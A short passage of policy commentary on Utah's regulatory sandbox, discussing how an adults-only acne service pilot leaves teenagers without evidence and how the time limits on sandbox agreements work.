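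The people these limits disadvantage are often those the tests left out. Teenagers cannot use Utah's acne service, although many of them have acne. The company's medical adviser told KSL he hopes to extend it to patients from age 13. Excluding teenagers is reasonable while there is no evidence about them, but the pilot will not produce any because it enrols only adults. The limit will remain by default unless someone plans and funds a separate study.

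Utah's time limits at least force a decision about the pilot itself. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. After that, the company must follow the ordinary rules unless the legislature or the responsible agency has changed them.
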